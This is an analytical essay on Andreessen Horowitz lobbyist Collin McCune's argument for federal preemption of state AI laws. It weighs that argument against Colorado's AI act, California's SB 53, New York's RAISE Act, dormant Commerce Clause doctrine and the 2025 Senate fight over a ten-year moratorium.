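# Collin McCune's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

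## Who is Collin McCune, and what does he want Congress to do?

Collin McCune is head of government affairs and chief Washington lobbyist at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He argues that Congress should write one national set of rules for artificial intelligence models, and that it should displace many of the rules states have begun to write. Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at the firm, estimated the number of state bills in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a spring 2026 conversation with McCune. He counted about 1,500 AI bills in that year's state sessions and more than 1,000 the year before, of which around 200 became law. Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

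### From the House to a16z

McCune was a House staffer from 2013 to 2022. The lobbying disclosures in ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* show that he worked in Representative Bill Shuster's office from 2013, for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee from 2014, and as policy director of the Rules Committee from 2018. That last job was largely about procedure, because the Rules Committee sets the terms on which major bills reach the House floor. From 2019 to 2022 he worked for the Financial Services Committee, where he became deputy staff director under Patrick McHenry, its senior Republican. His a16z biography, *Collin McCune*, says he worked there on the CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief package of 2020, and on bills about stablecoins and digital asset markets.

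McCune joined a16z's crypto arm in early November 2022, just as the exchange FTX began to collapse. He told Schwartz (2022) that December, in *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation*, that he saw his role as a bridge between the industry and Washington. His job has since expanded to cover the whole firm's political and policy strategy, of which AI is one part.

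People outside the firm pay attention to his views largely because of his access. In February 2026, Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq reported in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* that a16z was regularly the "first outside call" for senior Republican aides and top White House officials when they were considering AI measures that might matter to the industry, and that McCune was the person they sounded out. The reporters relied on people who were working, or had worked, in the White House or Congress. One senior aide told the reporters that when Republicans considered using a defense bill in late 2025 to block state AI laws, McCune was the first person outside government to get a call, and he helped coordinate the effort, which failed.

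A former White House official went further and told the reporters that the firm could veto nearly any AI proposal. The Revolving Door Project's watchdog profile, *Marc Andreessen*, attributes that veto to McCune personally, which seems to stretch what the official said. McCune said that Trump alone had made the administration's AI policy. Most of the people who described McCune's influence did so anonymously, and only one called it a "veto". The defense bill episode is more specific evidence of his influence and its limits, since McCune could get the people drafting the provision on the phone, but they still couldn't pass it.

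### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails when the two conflict. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel discussion that Perault chaired, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem described three forms of preemption. Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not pass certain kinds of law. Without such a provision, a court may still find conflict preemption if nobody could obey both laws at once or if the state law undermines a policy that Congress adopted. A court may also find field preemption if federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room. Kedem advised Congress to be explicit, since courts presume that states are free to make their own laws.

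The federal law doesn't have to be the same kind of law as the state laws it displaces. Kedem gave the example of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. It blocks many claims under state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, even though it isn't a tort law itself. William Jay, another lawyer on the panel, said Congress can forbid a type of state law but can't order a state legislature to pass a law or make state officials enforce a federal program.

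Congress can use express preemption to set either a floor or a ceiling, depending on how much state law it wants to displace. A federal floor overrides weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones in place. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more, and many do. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Nutrition labels on packaged food are close to this, because a state generally can't require a different panel from the federal one.

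McCune needs federal rules on how companies build models to be a ceiling, meaning that states can't demand more than Congress does. If the rules were only a floor, California could set stricter ones, and any company selling nationwide would still have to follow them.

### Little Tech, and the line between use and development

McCune says he makes this case on behalf of "Little Tech." The firm's founders introduced the label in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), using it to mean tech startups, in contrast to the Big Tech incumbents. They also accuse large companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies. On a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast episode from September 2025, McCune asked how five people in a garage are supposed to comply with rules built for companies with thousand-person compliance teams.

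The label describes only part of what the firm owns. The Revolving Door Project counts OpenAI and xAI among the firm's investments and notes that Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The firm's definition of "little" may also be broad. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind that state's AI safety bill, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that when he asked a16z how to define a small developer, the firm proposed a cutoff of $50 billion in annual revenue from AI products. Bores complained that this would exempt every existing company.

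The firm's main principle for AI law is to regulate use, not development. It wants the law to punish people who do harm with AI, not to govern how companies build the models. Perault says McCune, the two founders and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, settled on this principle before Perault joined. He complains that listeners hear only "do not regulate." By regulating use he means enforcing consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law against anyone who breaks it with AI, and he told the podcast's host that policy should probably start with existing law but not end there. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z adds that any new law should address a risk for which there is evidence, and that its benefits should exceed its costs.

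The obvious objection is that the law would then act only after harm has occurred. Perault accepts that description but replies that American law generally works that way, and he compares the alternative to acting against a person because of a forecast that he may commit a crime. The analogy is loose, because the law already requires aircraft designs to be inspected and drugs to be tested before anybody gets hurt, and nobody thinks of this as punishing a future criminal. Much of the disagreement between a16z and its critics is about whether AI models should be treated like aircraft or like ordinary software.

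### What McCune asks for

McCune made his request most plainly on the September 2025 podcast. When the host asked what the firm would focus on over the following six months to a year, he put "some level of federal preemption" first. He specified, "We're not talking about preempting all state law." He wanted a federal framework for regulating models and "hopefully how the models can be used."

About three minutes earlier, Perault had proposed that Congress govern the national AI market and the development of AI, while states police harmful conduct inside their borders. McCune introduced his version as a continuation of "Matt's point," but his federal framework would also cover the use of AI. That includes a landlord screening tenants with a model, a hospital sorting patients, and a teenager talking to a companion chatbot. Perault's division would let a state write the rule if it saw harm in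 any of these. Under McCune's framework, Congress would write rules there too, and the states' remaining authority would depend on whether those rules were a floor or a ceiling, which McCune didn't specify.

"Hopefully" was a single spoken aside, and it may only express the firm's usual preference for regulating how AI is used. That reading fits well with a similar remark earlier in the episode, when McCune described the firm's work as being about how to regulate the underlying models and "hopefully the use of these models." But when he used the word again, he was describing what the *federal* framework should contain, seconds after raising preemption. In spring 2026 he repeated to a16z's audience that he did not want all state law preempted, and said he wanted a federal framework together with "certain state frameworks." His model was financial services, where federal agencies such as the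 Securities and Exchange Commission regulate alongside the states. This is a real commitment to leaving the states some role, though he didn't specify how much.

Perault has been more specific, and over time he has accepted more state regulation. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposed that Congress regulate the "design, construction, and performance" of models, along with liability for content and intellectual property. States would enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, crime, civil rights and antitrust. By spring 2026 he was also willing to let states pass fraud statutes written specifically for AI. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would not have allowed such statutes. Perault described the moratorium as exempting generally applicable laws, which cover conduct regardless of the technology used.

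### What the national framework would contain

a16z set out its request to Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* on December 17, 2025. The text lists no author, but the summary of McCune's newest piece on his a16z staff page matches the roadmap's closing lines word for word, so the firm evidently counts the roadmap as his work, perhaps with co-authors.

The roadmap has nine parts. Four are about public investment: training workers, widening access to computing power and data, funding research, and putting AI to use in government agencies. The other five deal with rules and risks, and the one that bears most directly on model developers is a national transparency standard. Developers of base models, the general-purpose systems on which others build products, would disclose:

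- who built the model
- when it came out, and what period its training data covers
- what its intended uses are, and what kinds of input and output it supports
- which languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. a16z compares the list to a nutrition label. Doug Calidas, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that it covers only the most basic information. That seems right, since most developers already publish nearly all of it. The firm defends the list by arguing that the Constitution limits what government can force companies to disclose, and that heavier paperwork favors companies with more lawyers.

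On catastrophic risk, a16z suggests that a technical federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or nuclear attacks or evading human control. It does not propose requiring developers to submit their models to that office or to hold back a model that does badly. Congress would therefore take charge of regulating model development but would at first require very little of developers.

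The roadmap proposes stricter rules for how AI is used. Criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law would apply to cases involving AI, and enforcement agencies would get money and technical staff to bring those cases. Children under 13 could not use AI services without a parent's consent. If a provider knows a user is between 13 and 17, it would have to offer parental controls and state clearly that the system is neither a human nor a licensed professional. Providers would also need protocols for responding to users who talk about suicide.

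These are federal rules on how people use AI, which is what McCune had hoped for in September. But the roadmap also leaves harmful use to the states, and lists children's safety among the subjects they can regulate. Instead of using the word "preemption", a16z writes of "expressly establishing congressional leadership" over development, with safe harbors to confirm that states can regulate use and that tort claims can proceed. Suppose a state bans companion chatbots for everyone under 18, a kind of ban that both McCune and Perault oppose. The safe harbor might protect the ban, but a chatbot company could argue that conflict preemption applies because Congress chose parental controls over a ban and the state is undermining that choice. A statute based on the roadmap wouldn't clearly settle the dispute.

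### Which state laws would stand

California's existing law against unfair business practices would clearly survive federal preemption, so a company that cheats its customers with a chatbot could still be sued under it. Perault himself pointed to a legal advisory in which the state's attorney general explained that this law already protects consumers from the misuse of AI.

California's SB 53 would probably be preempted. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it requires developers of highly advanced AI models to issue transparency and safety reports, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. Because the requirement depends on the model a company builds, and not on whether anyone has been harmed, it falls on the development side of the line a16z draws. The firm's roadmap doesn't name SB 53, but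 the firm paid lobbyists to oppose the bill, according to the Revolving Door Project, and McCune has criticized similar frameworks for burdening startups without necessarily keeping anyone safe. The proposed federal disclosures include nothing that would replace SB 53's safety reports.

Colorado's 2024 AI act is harder to classify as a rule about use or development. On the a16z podcast, Perault said it required a company to determine whether it was putting AI to a high-risk use. If so, the company usually had to assess the likely impact and sometimes audit its technology for bias. That looks like a rule about use, aimed at discrimination, which states have long policed. Perault still objected to it as paperwork that might or might not reduce bias. He preferred an alternative bill that made it illegal to violate the state's anti-discrimination law with AI. The Colorado act bothers him because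 its duties apply before any harm occurs, and a federal statute that separated use from development wouldn't necessarily preempt it. If Congress wants to preempt such laws, it will have to draw a different line from the one a16z promotes.

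## Why does McCune say state rules should give way, and do his reasons hold?

McCune gives four reasons. He says that compliance costs crush small companies, other industries already have national frameworks, the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and America will lose to China without a national standard. The constitutional argument is mostly Perault's, though McCune endorses it.

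### The five-person startup

McCune develops his point about five people in a garage in *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), an essay for a16z. A large company has lawyers to read each new statute, and it can afford the fine if they get something wrong. A startup often has no general counsel, so the founders must read new laws themselves or miss them. Perault told McCune in spring 2026 that a16z had warned one of its portfolio companies about a state bill that the company hadn't been following and that would have more or less put it out of business. Perault named neither the company nor the state, so outsiders can't check the story, but it's plausible for a small team of engineers.

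Differences between states make this worse. The startup advocacy group Engine argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the main problem is inconsistency, not any single rule. A company with users in a dozen states may have to meet a dozen sets of obligations.

McCune's historical example is Dodd-Frank, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. He points out that more than a thousand community banks have closed since it passed, while the biggest banks grew. Small banks had been disappearing for decades before that, so the law can't explain all the closures. A bigger problem is that Dodd-Frank is a federal law. At most it shows that heavy rules hurt small firms, and they would hurt just as much if Congress wrote them. McCune's point about cost supports preemption only if Congress writes lighter rules than the states do, or if complying with differing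 state rules is itself expensive.

### How many state laws are there?

Perault's spoken estimate of around 200 state AI laws in 2025 is higher than the published counts. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, puts the 2025 total at 159 laws, using the count of the New York University center he directs. The counts probably differ because the trackers use different definitions of an AI law.

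Ramaswamy and Perault noted in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that the roughly 1,500 bills Perault counted for 2026 came from 45 states. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

Most state AI laws don't require AI companies to do anything. Many fund research, set rules for government agencies or ban deepfakes. Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 for *Patchwork or Consensus?*, an Institute for Family Studies memo, and found that only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. Deployers are the businesses and agencies that use AI systems, so even fewer laws cover building models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the state bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He would be surprised if more than about 40 bills a year mattered for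 frontier development, and most of those never pass. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) had laws overseeing frontier models by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The patchwork of state laws that a typical startup faces therefore mostly regulates products, and chatbots are the clearest case. Babwah Brennen found that states enacted 14 companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape." Most of the new laws require operators to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. But the laws differ on age verification and parental supervision, which could force a small company to build different sign-up pages for different states. This is good evidence for McCune's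 complaint. However, a16z's roadmap lets states regulate children's safety, so a federal statute confined to model development would leave much of this patchwork in place.

### Colorado's AI act and its replacement

Of the state laws, Colorado's 2024 AI act best fits the firm's complaint. It classed AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan as high-risk. Suppose a five-person startup sold software that ranked job applicants. The act gave the startup a duty of care to prevent discrimination and required it to disclose the product's risks. An employer using the software had the same duty of care and had to document impact assessments.

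State officials as well as lobbyists make McCune's complaint. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime." He and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, have also warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" makes it hard to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

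Colorado postponed the act until June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the company argued that the act compelled speech and that it regulated conduct outside Colorado because it applied to any AI system affecting even one resident. The Justice Department joined the suit and argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

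Weiser agreed to delay enforcement. The court then barred him from enforcing the act, or any replacement, for violations that occur before it rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within two weeks after that ruling.

On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the court blocks it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. The startup with the hiring software must give employers documentation of what the product is for, what kinds of data trained it, its known limits and how a person should review its output. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software and, if it turns someone down, explain the decision within 30 days. That applicant can correct wrong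 data and ask for a human to reconsider, where this is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

McCune can fairly say that Colorado, the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, wrote a burdensome one. But Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, without any involvement from Congress. The repeal took two years, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine attributes it partly to pressure from industry and the xAI lawsuit.

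### Which companies the frontier laws cover

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate model development more directly than Colorado's law did, but they exempt nearly all startups. SB 53 sets thresholds of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model) and $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that the law applies to only a handful of actors. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, said the 2025 bill would cover only companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models, PYMNTS reported. Even a company with very few employees can afford a lawyer if it spends that much on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that is closer to California's law, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

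Perault addressed this point on a16z's September 2025 podcast, where he said people often reassure him that a framework will apply to only three or five companies. The firm doesn't want a market in which only five companies build at the frontier, so it worries about the startup that hopes to be the sixth. Some critics of SB 53 also fear that companies will stay just under its thresholds to avoid its duties. Both concerns are reasonable for well-funded challengers, but McCune usually asks lawmakers to picture a much smaller company.

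Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, add that the RAISE Act could apply to a developer outside New York because somebody else used its model in the state. That would matter most for open-source developers, who can't control where people use their models. The act would still cover only developers above a certain size.

Nobody seems to have measured how much state AI laws cost the companies that must follow them. McCune's essay gives no figure. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, says that inconsistent state rules can increase compliance costs, but doesn't say by how much. The best number Perault and Ramaswamy offer comes from a study of Europe's privacy law, after which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.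 This is evidence that regulation can hit small firms harder. But the European law is a single set of rules for the whole market, so the study is little help in estimating the cost of differing state laws.

### Is AI like banking?

McCune takes financial services as his model. He told a16z's audience in spring 2026 that every major industry except insurance combines federal and state frameworks in a similar way. He asked whether anyone would abolish the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or the agencies that insure deposits and supervise national banks, and let California set the standards for everyone. Few people would, and the example shows that federal and state regulators can share an industry.

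McCune wants AI to have the federal preemption that comes with financial regulation, but that regulation is much heavier than anything a16z proposes for AI. The SEC requires companies that sell stock to the public to register and publish audited accounts. A national bank needs a federal charter before it can open, and examiners inspect it afterward. a16z's roadmap would have AI developers publish a short list of facts about their models. McCune opposes any agency that must approve a model before release. He also opposes letting the biggest AI companies draft standards for a regulator to approve, because he says they would write rules that shut out startups, though he acknowledged that this arrangement is common in finance.

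States also have a lot of power over finance. They charter and supervise their own banks, license lenders and prosecute securities fraud. New York's Department of Financial Services has licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015. Intelligibberish reports that the same department now oversees frontier AI developers under the amended RAISE Act. If Congress split power over AI the way it is split in finance, New York might well keep that role.

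McCune made an exception for insurance, where states are the main regulators. National insurers have dealt with fifty state regulators for generations, which may be expensive but hasn't destroyed the industry. McCune said in 2025 that no technology could survive under a fifty-state patchwork, so he needs to explain why AI resembles banking more than insurance.

Aviation is a better example from McCune's essay. He writes that inconsistent state and federal rules held back airlines in the 1920s and 1930s, until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 centralized regulation. Aircraft cross state lines constantly, as AI models do. But the act also gave federal regulators control over fares and routes, and they let no new major airline into the market for forty years. This makes it an awkward precedent for McCune, whose main worry is that regulation protects incumbents.

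### What the Commerce Clause says about state AI laws

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits the states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault relies on it to argue that states may not take over the national AI market just because Congress hasn't acted.

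Perault and Ramaswamy list three ways a state law can violate the limit. It can discriminate against out-of-state businesses, control conduct wholly outside the state, or burden interstate commerce far more than it helps local people. State AI laws rarely favor local companies, so a challenge would usually rest on the other two grounds.

Courts use the Pike balancing test, from the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, to decide whether a state law burdens interstate commerce too much. They strike the law down only if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits. For example, a California law that requires audits might fail if the audits cost a Washington State developer a great deal and make Californians hardly any safer.

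The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could change their whole operation, set aside part of it for California, or stop selling there. The Court held that compliance costs alone did not make the law unconstitutional. But six justices wanted to keep the Pike test, and four would have struck the law down, partly because it would raise prices by about 9%.

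Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI startups have fewer choices than pig farmers, because they can't easily keep their products out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. This is persuasive for open-source developers, who release models that anyone can download. It is less persuasive for a company that sells subscriptions, which could refuse customers with a Colorado billing address.

Two legal scholars quoted by Ramaswamy and Perault have a more basic objection to the test. They argue that federal courts can't do this kind of cost-benefit analysis "with any rigor" unless they change their methods drastically. Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for a16z, largely agree. They ask whether $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive", and find no answer in the case law. They propose that legislatures attach estimates of costs, benefits and alternatives to every AI bill,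 though they say this shouldn't become a barrier to legislating. The proposal amounts to an impact assessment for lawmakers, although a16z dislikes impact assessments for companies.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who sides with a16z, concedes in the firm's *Who Regulates AI?* (2025) that the vast majority of state AI bills are narrow and deal with matters that states normally police. He objects to the few that would change how companies build the technology, and says allowing them would be like letting California redesign every car engine in the country. California has set its own vehicle emissions standards for decades, and carmakers adapted. But it needed federal permission, which helps Frazier's case that such decisions belong to Congress.

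Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt state AI laws. The dispute is over whether it should, and McCune can't settle that by appealing to the dormant Commerce Clause. Companies don't need Congress to remove a state law that courts find unconstitutional. But if courts uphold the law, the state was within its rights to pass it, and McCune must show that preempting it would be good policy.

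### Would America lose to China?

In spring 2026 McCune made his most dramatic claim, telling a16z's audience that without a federal standard, "we will lose this AI race to China." The only reason he gave was that America could not create the national AI market it needs.

That conclusion follows only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter next to the other things that affect the race, such as chips, electricity and talent. The federal rules that replace those laws must also cause less delay. McCune doesn't offer evidence for any of these claims.

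The claim also fits poorly with his argument about startups. He says that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance, and large companies build most of the leading models. If he is right, state rules should barely slow work on the leading American models. He could reply that today's startup may overtake the leaders in a few years. That is possible, but the damage from state rules would then be slow and hard to predict.

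We can't tell from the state of the race with China in 2026 whether he is right. An American lead would show that existing state laws haven't prevented one, but most of those laws are new, and Colorado's original act never took effect. If China caught up, state law would be only one of many possible explanations. To test his claim, researchers would need to compare American developers subject to strict state rules with similar developers that aren't, which is difficult because the big states' laws apply to nearly every leading company.

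China's approach doesn't do much to support McCune's case either. a16z argues that China is moving fast to standardize and scale while American companies deal with conflicting state laws. But since 2023 China has required many companies that offer chatbots to the public to undergo a government security assessment, which is much closer to the licensing McCune opposes than to the light national standard he wants. When he warned on a16z's 2025 podcast that regulation could let China win the race, his example was nuclear power. He said America had built two or three new plants in fifty years, and he blamed a federal agency for this, not the states.

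### Should states be allowed to experiment?

The traditional case for state lawmaking is that states can try different rules and learn from the results. McCune and his colleagues accept part of this case. In his essay, McCune praises Arizona and Utah for their regulatory sandboxes, which let young companies test products under controlled conditions. Ramaswamy and Perault suggest that states test different regulatory designs in parallel and compare the outcomes.

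Lawmakers in other states have already borrowed from the companion-chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Eight of the states that passed similar laws in early 2026 were under full Republican control. Hayden sees a growing consensus in state law that Congress could use as a template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of agreement on frontier models, where several states have proposed that developers publish safety frameworks.

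The states' rules still differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's original bill gave them 72 hours, according to CCIA. Illinois has added yearly outside audits. A large developer could satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and paying for the audit. Fifty sets of rules become truly unworkable only if some contradict each other, and Adler has asked critics of state laws to identify the contradictions.

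Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, rejects the idea of states as laboratories. He argued in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany shouldn't dictate AI policy for the whole country. Brookings agrees that California's SB 53 effectively sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in the state. This is a serious democratic objection, since a Texan can't vote out California's legislators. But if companies everywhere follow California's rule, the complaint about a patchwork of fifty rules is weaker.

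### Whom would preemption help?

a16z has invested in companies that preemption would free from state rules, including OpenAI and xAI. McCune is aware of how this looks. "It sounds like I'm pitching my book," he said on a16z's 2025 podcast, meaning that he seemed to be talking up the firm's own investments. He argued that its interests match the country's, because its companies will create jobs and build technology for national security. He joked that half the offices he visits want him thrown out.

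Perault answered that the firm's funds run for ten years, so it would lose money if people came to see AI products as scams or as bad for their communities. That is a good reply to the charge of chasing quick profits, but it is weaker when the person harmed isn't the customer. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software didn't buy the software and may never find out what it did, so the company that sold it could still do well for a decade.

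Critics also say that a16z speaks for startups while siding with the biggest companies. Perault told the same podcast that the firm won't oppose preemption just because large companies support it, since it thinks startups would benefit too. A policy can help both, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act have size thresholds, so nearly all the immediate relief from preempting them would go to large developers. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta, both large companies, opposed the RAISE Act, arguing that it would burden small developers.

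McCune accuses his opponents of a "baptists and bootleggers" alliance, in which idealists campaign for a rule and businesses profit from it. The description fits the coalition for preemption about as well. That self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence of what state laws cost startups, though it doesn't make McCune's argument wrong. Ramaswamy and Perault want the Commerce Department to collect anonymous reports of compliance costs from companies. a16z could start by surveying its portfolio companies and publishing the results.

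## What would the ten-year moratorium have done, and why did the Senate remove it 99-1?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a section to their budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. McCune says people misread the provision from the start, and he is partly right.

### What the House text said

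The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the version that the House passed. That version would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

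The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Ordinary credit scoring would seem to qualify.

The text exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that met these conditions:

- The law's main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
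- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems that weren't AI.
- Any fee was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

The bill contained no federal rules for AI companies to replace the state ones. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that the moratorium would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing."

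Congress has done something like this before. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which blocked certain state taxes on the internet without creating federal ones. Bullock accepts that such laws can be wise, but says none was nearly as broad as the moratorium. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, for example, it stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services but left alone their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage.

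The lack of federal rules might also have exposed the moratorium to a legal challenge. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there.

### Was it a ban on all state AI law?

In spring 2026, McCune complained to a16z's audience about a "meme" that Congress had tried to stop states from passing any AI legislation. He said this was "simply not true." Whether he is right depends on the kind of state law.

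Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell fake investments, and a state sues it under a fraud statute that never mentions AI. Frazier and Thierer expected general laws like this to survive the moratorium, and Perault says the same. But the text was poorly drafted. It joined its three conditions for exemption with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them, and no fraud statute has the main purpose of making AI easier to deploy. The company could therefore have argued that the moratorium blocked the suit. A court would probably still have let the case proceed, because a law against fraud doesn't really regulate AI and courts often read unclear preemption clauses narrowly.

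Now suppose the state passes a statute against fraud committed with AI. If the statute created only civil liability, the moratorium would probably have blocked it for singling out AI. If it carried a criminal penalty, the House version would have allowed it. The Senate's first version, according to the text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), had no exception for criminal penalties, so even a criminal statute would have been at risk. Perault has acknowledged that the moratorium was stricter here than a16z's position, which would let states pass such a statute.

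The moratorium would most clearly have blocked a law that makes only AI companies assess the likely impact of their products, as Colorado's original act did. Frazier and Thierer agree that a requirement like this could be preempted. They advised states to write neutral laws instead, such as an anti-discrimination rule covering all automated decision-making in lending. But the moratorium also protected automated decision systems, which would have included most automated lending software, so it might have blocked even that rule.

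McCune is right that states would have kept a lot of law they could use against AI companies. He told a16z's audience that states would have "all kinds of authorities" even if they never passed another bill, which is a good answer to people who think only new AI laws can protect anyone. But the moratorium would have taken away nearly all the regulation states had written specifically for AI, including laws already in force.

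Supporters also spread the confusion. The venture capital trade association NVCA (2025) wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune to support a moratorium on "all state and local" AI regulation, which is the reading McCune complains about. An AEI commentary made the opposite mistake and said the moratorium would merely stop states from creating new AI-specific rules.

### How the provision changed in the Senate

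The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which let the Senate pass the bill by a simple majority. They held 53 Senate seats, so an ordinary bill would have needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster.

The Byrd rule requires every provision in a reconciliation bill to directly concern the budget, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws doesn't obviously do that. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who agreed that the country couldn't have a patchwork of fifty states' laws, told Fortune (2025) he was unsure the House's ban could pass the Senate.

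Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. It added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion for extending internet service. States could receive funding only if they did not enforce their AI laws. This connected the moratorium to the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it complied with the Byrd rule.

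Republicans revised the text later in June and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," but people disagreed about how much money a state could lose under it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a summary of Cruz's revision, said the pause was a condition only for states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. According to a critical analysis that the committee also hosts on its website, the new text would freeze the entire broadband program. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed with the critics when he spoke to Axios (2025).

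The wording partly supported the critics. According to the text quoted by the Center for American Progress, the pause covered states that received money "made available under this section," and that section governs the whole broadband program.

Neither reading was good for McCune. If Cruz was right, California could have turned down its share of $500 million and kept enforcing its AI laws, and a startup with users there would have gained little. If the critics were right, the pressure on states would have been much stronger, but senators who supported the pause would have risked their own states' broadband money.

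Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Cruz's language would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. The two negotiated a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn abandoned the compromise on June 30. She said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* that the provision could still let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

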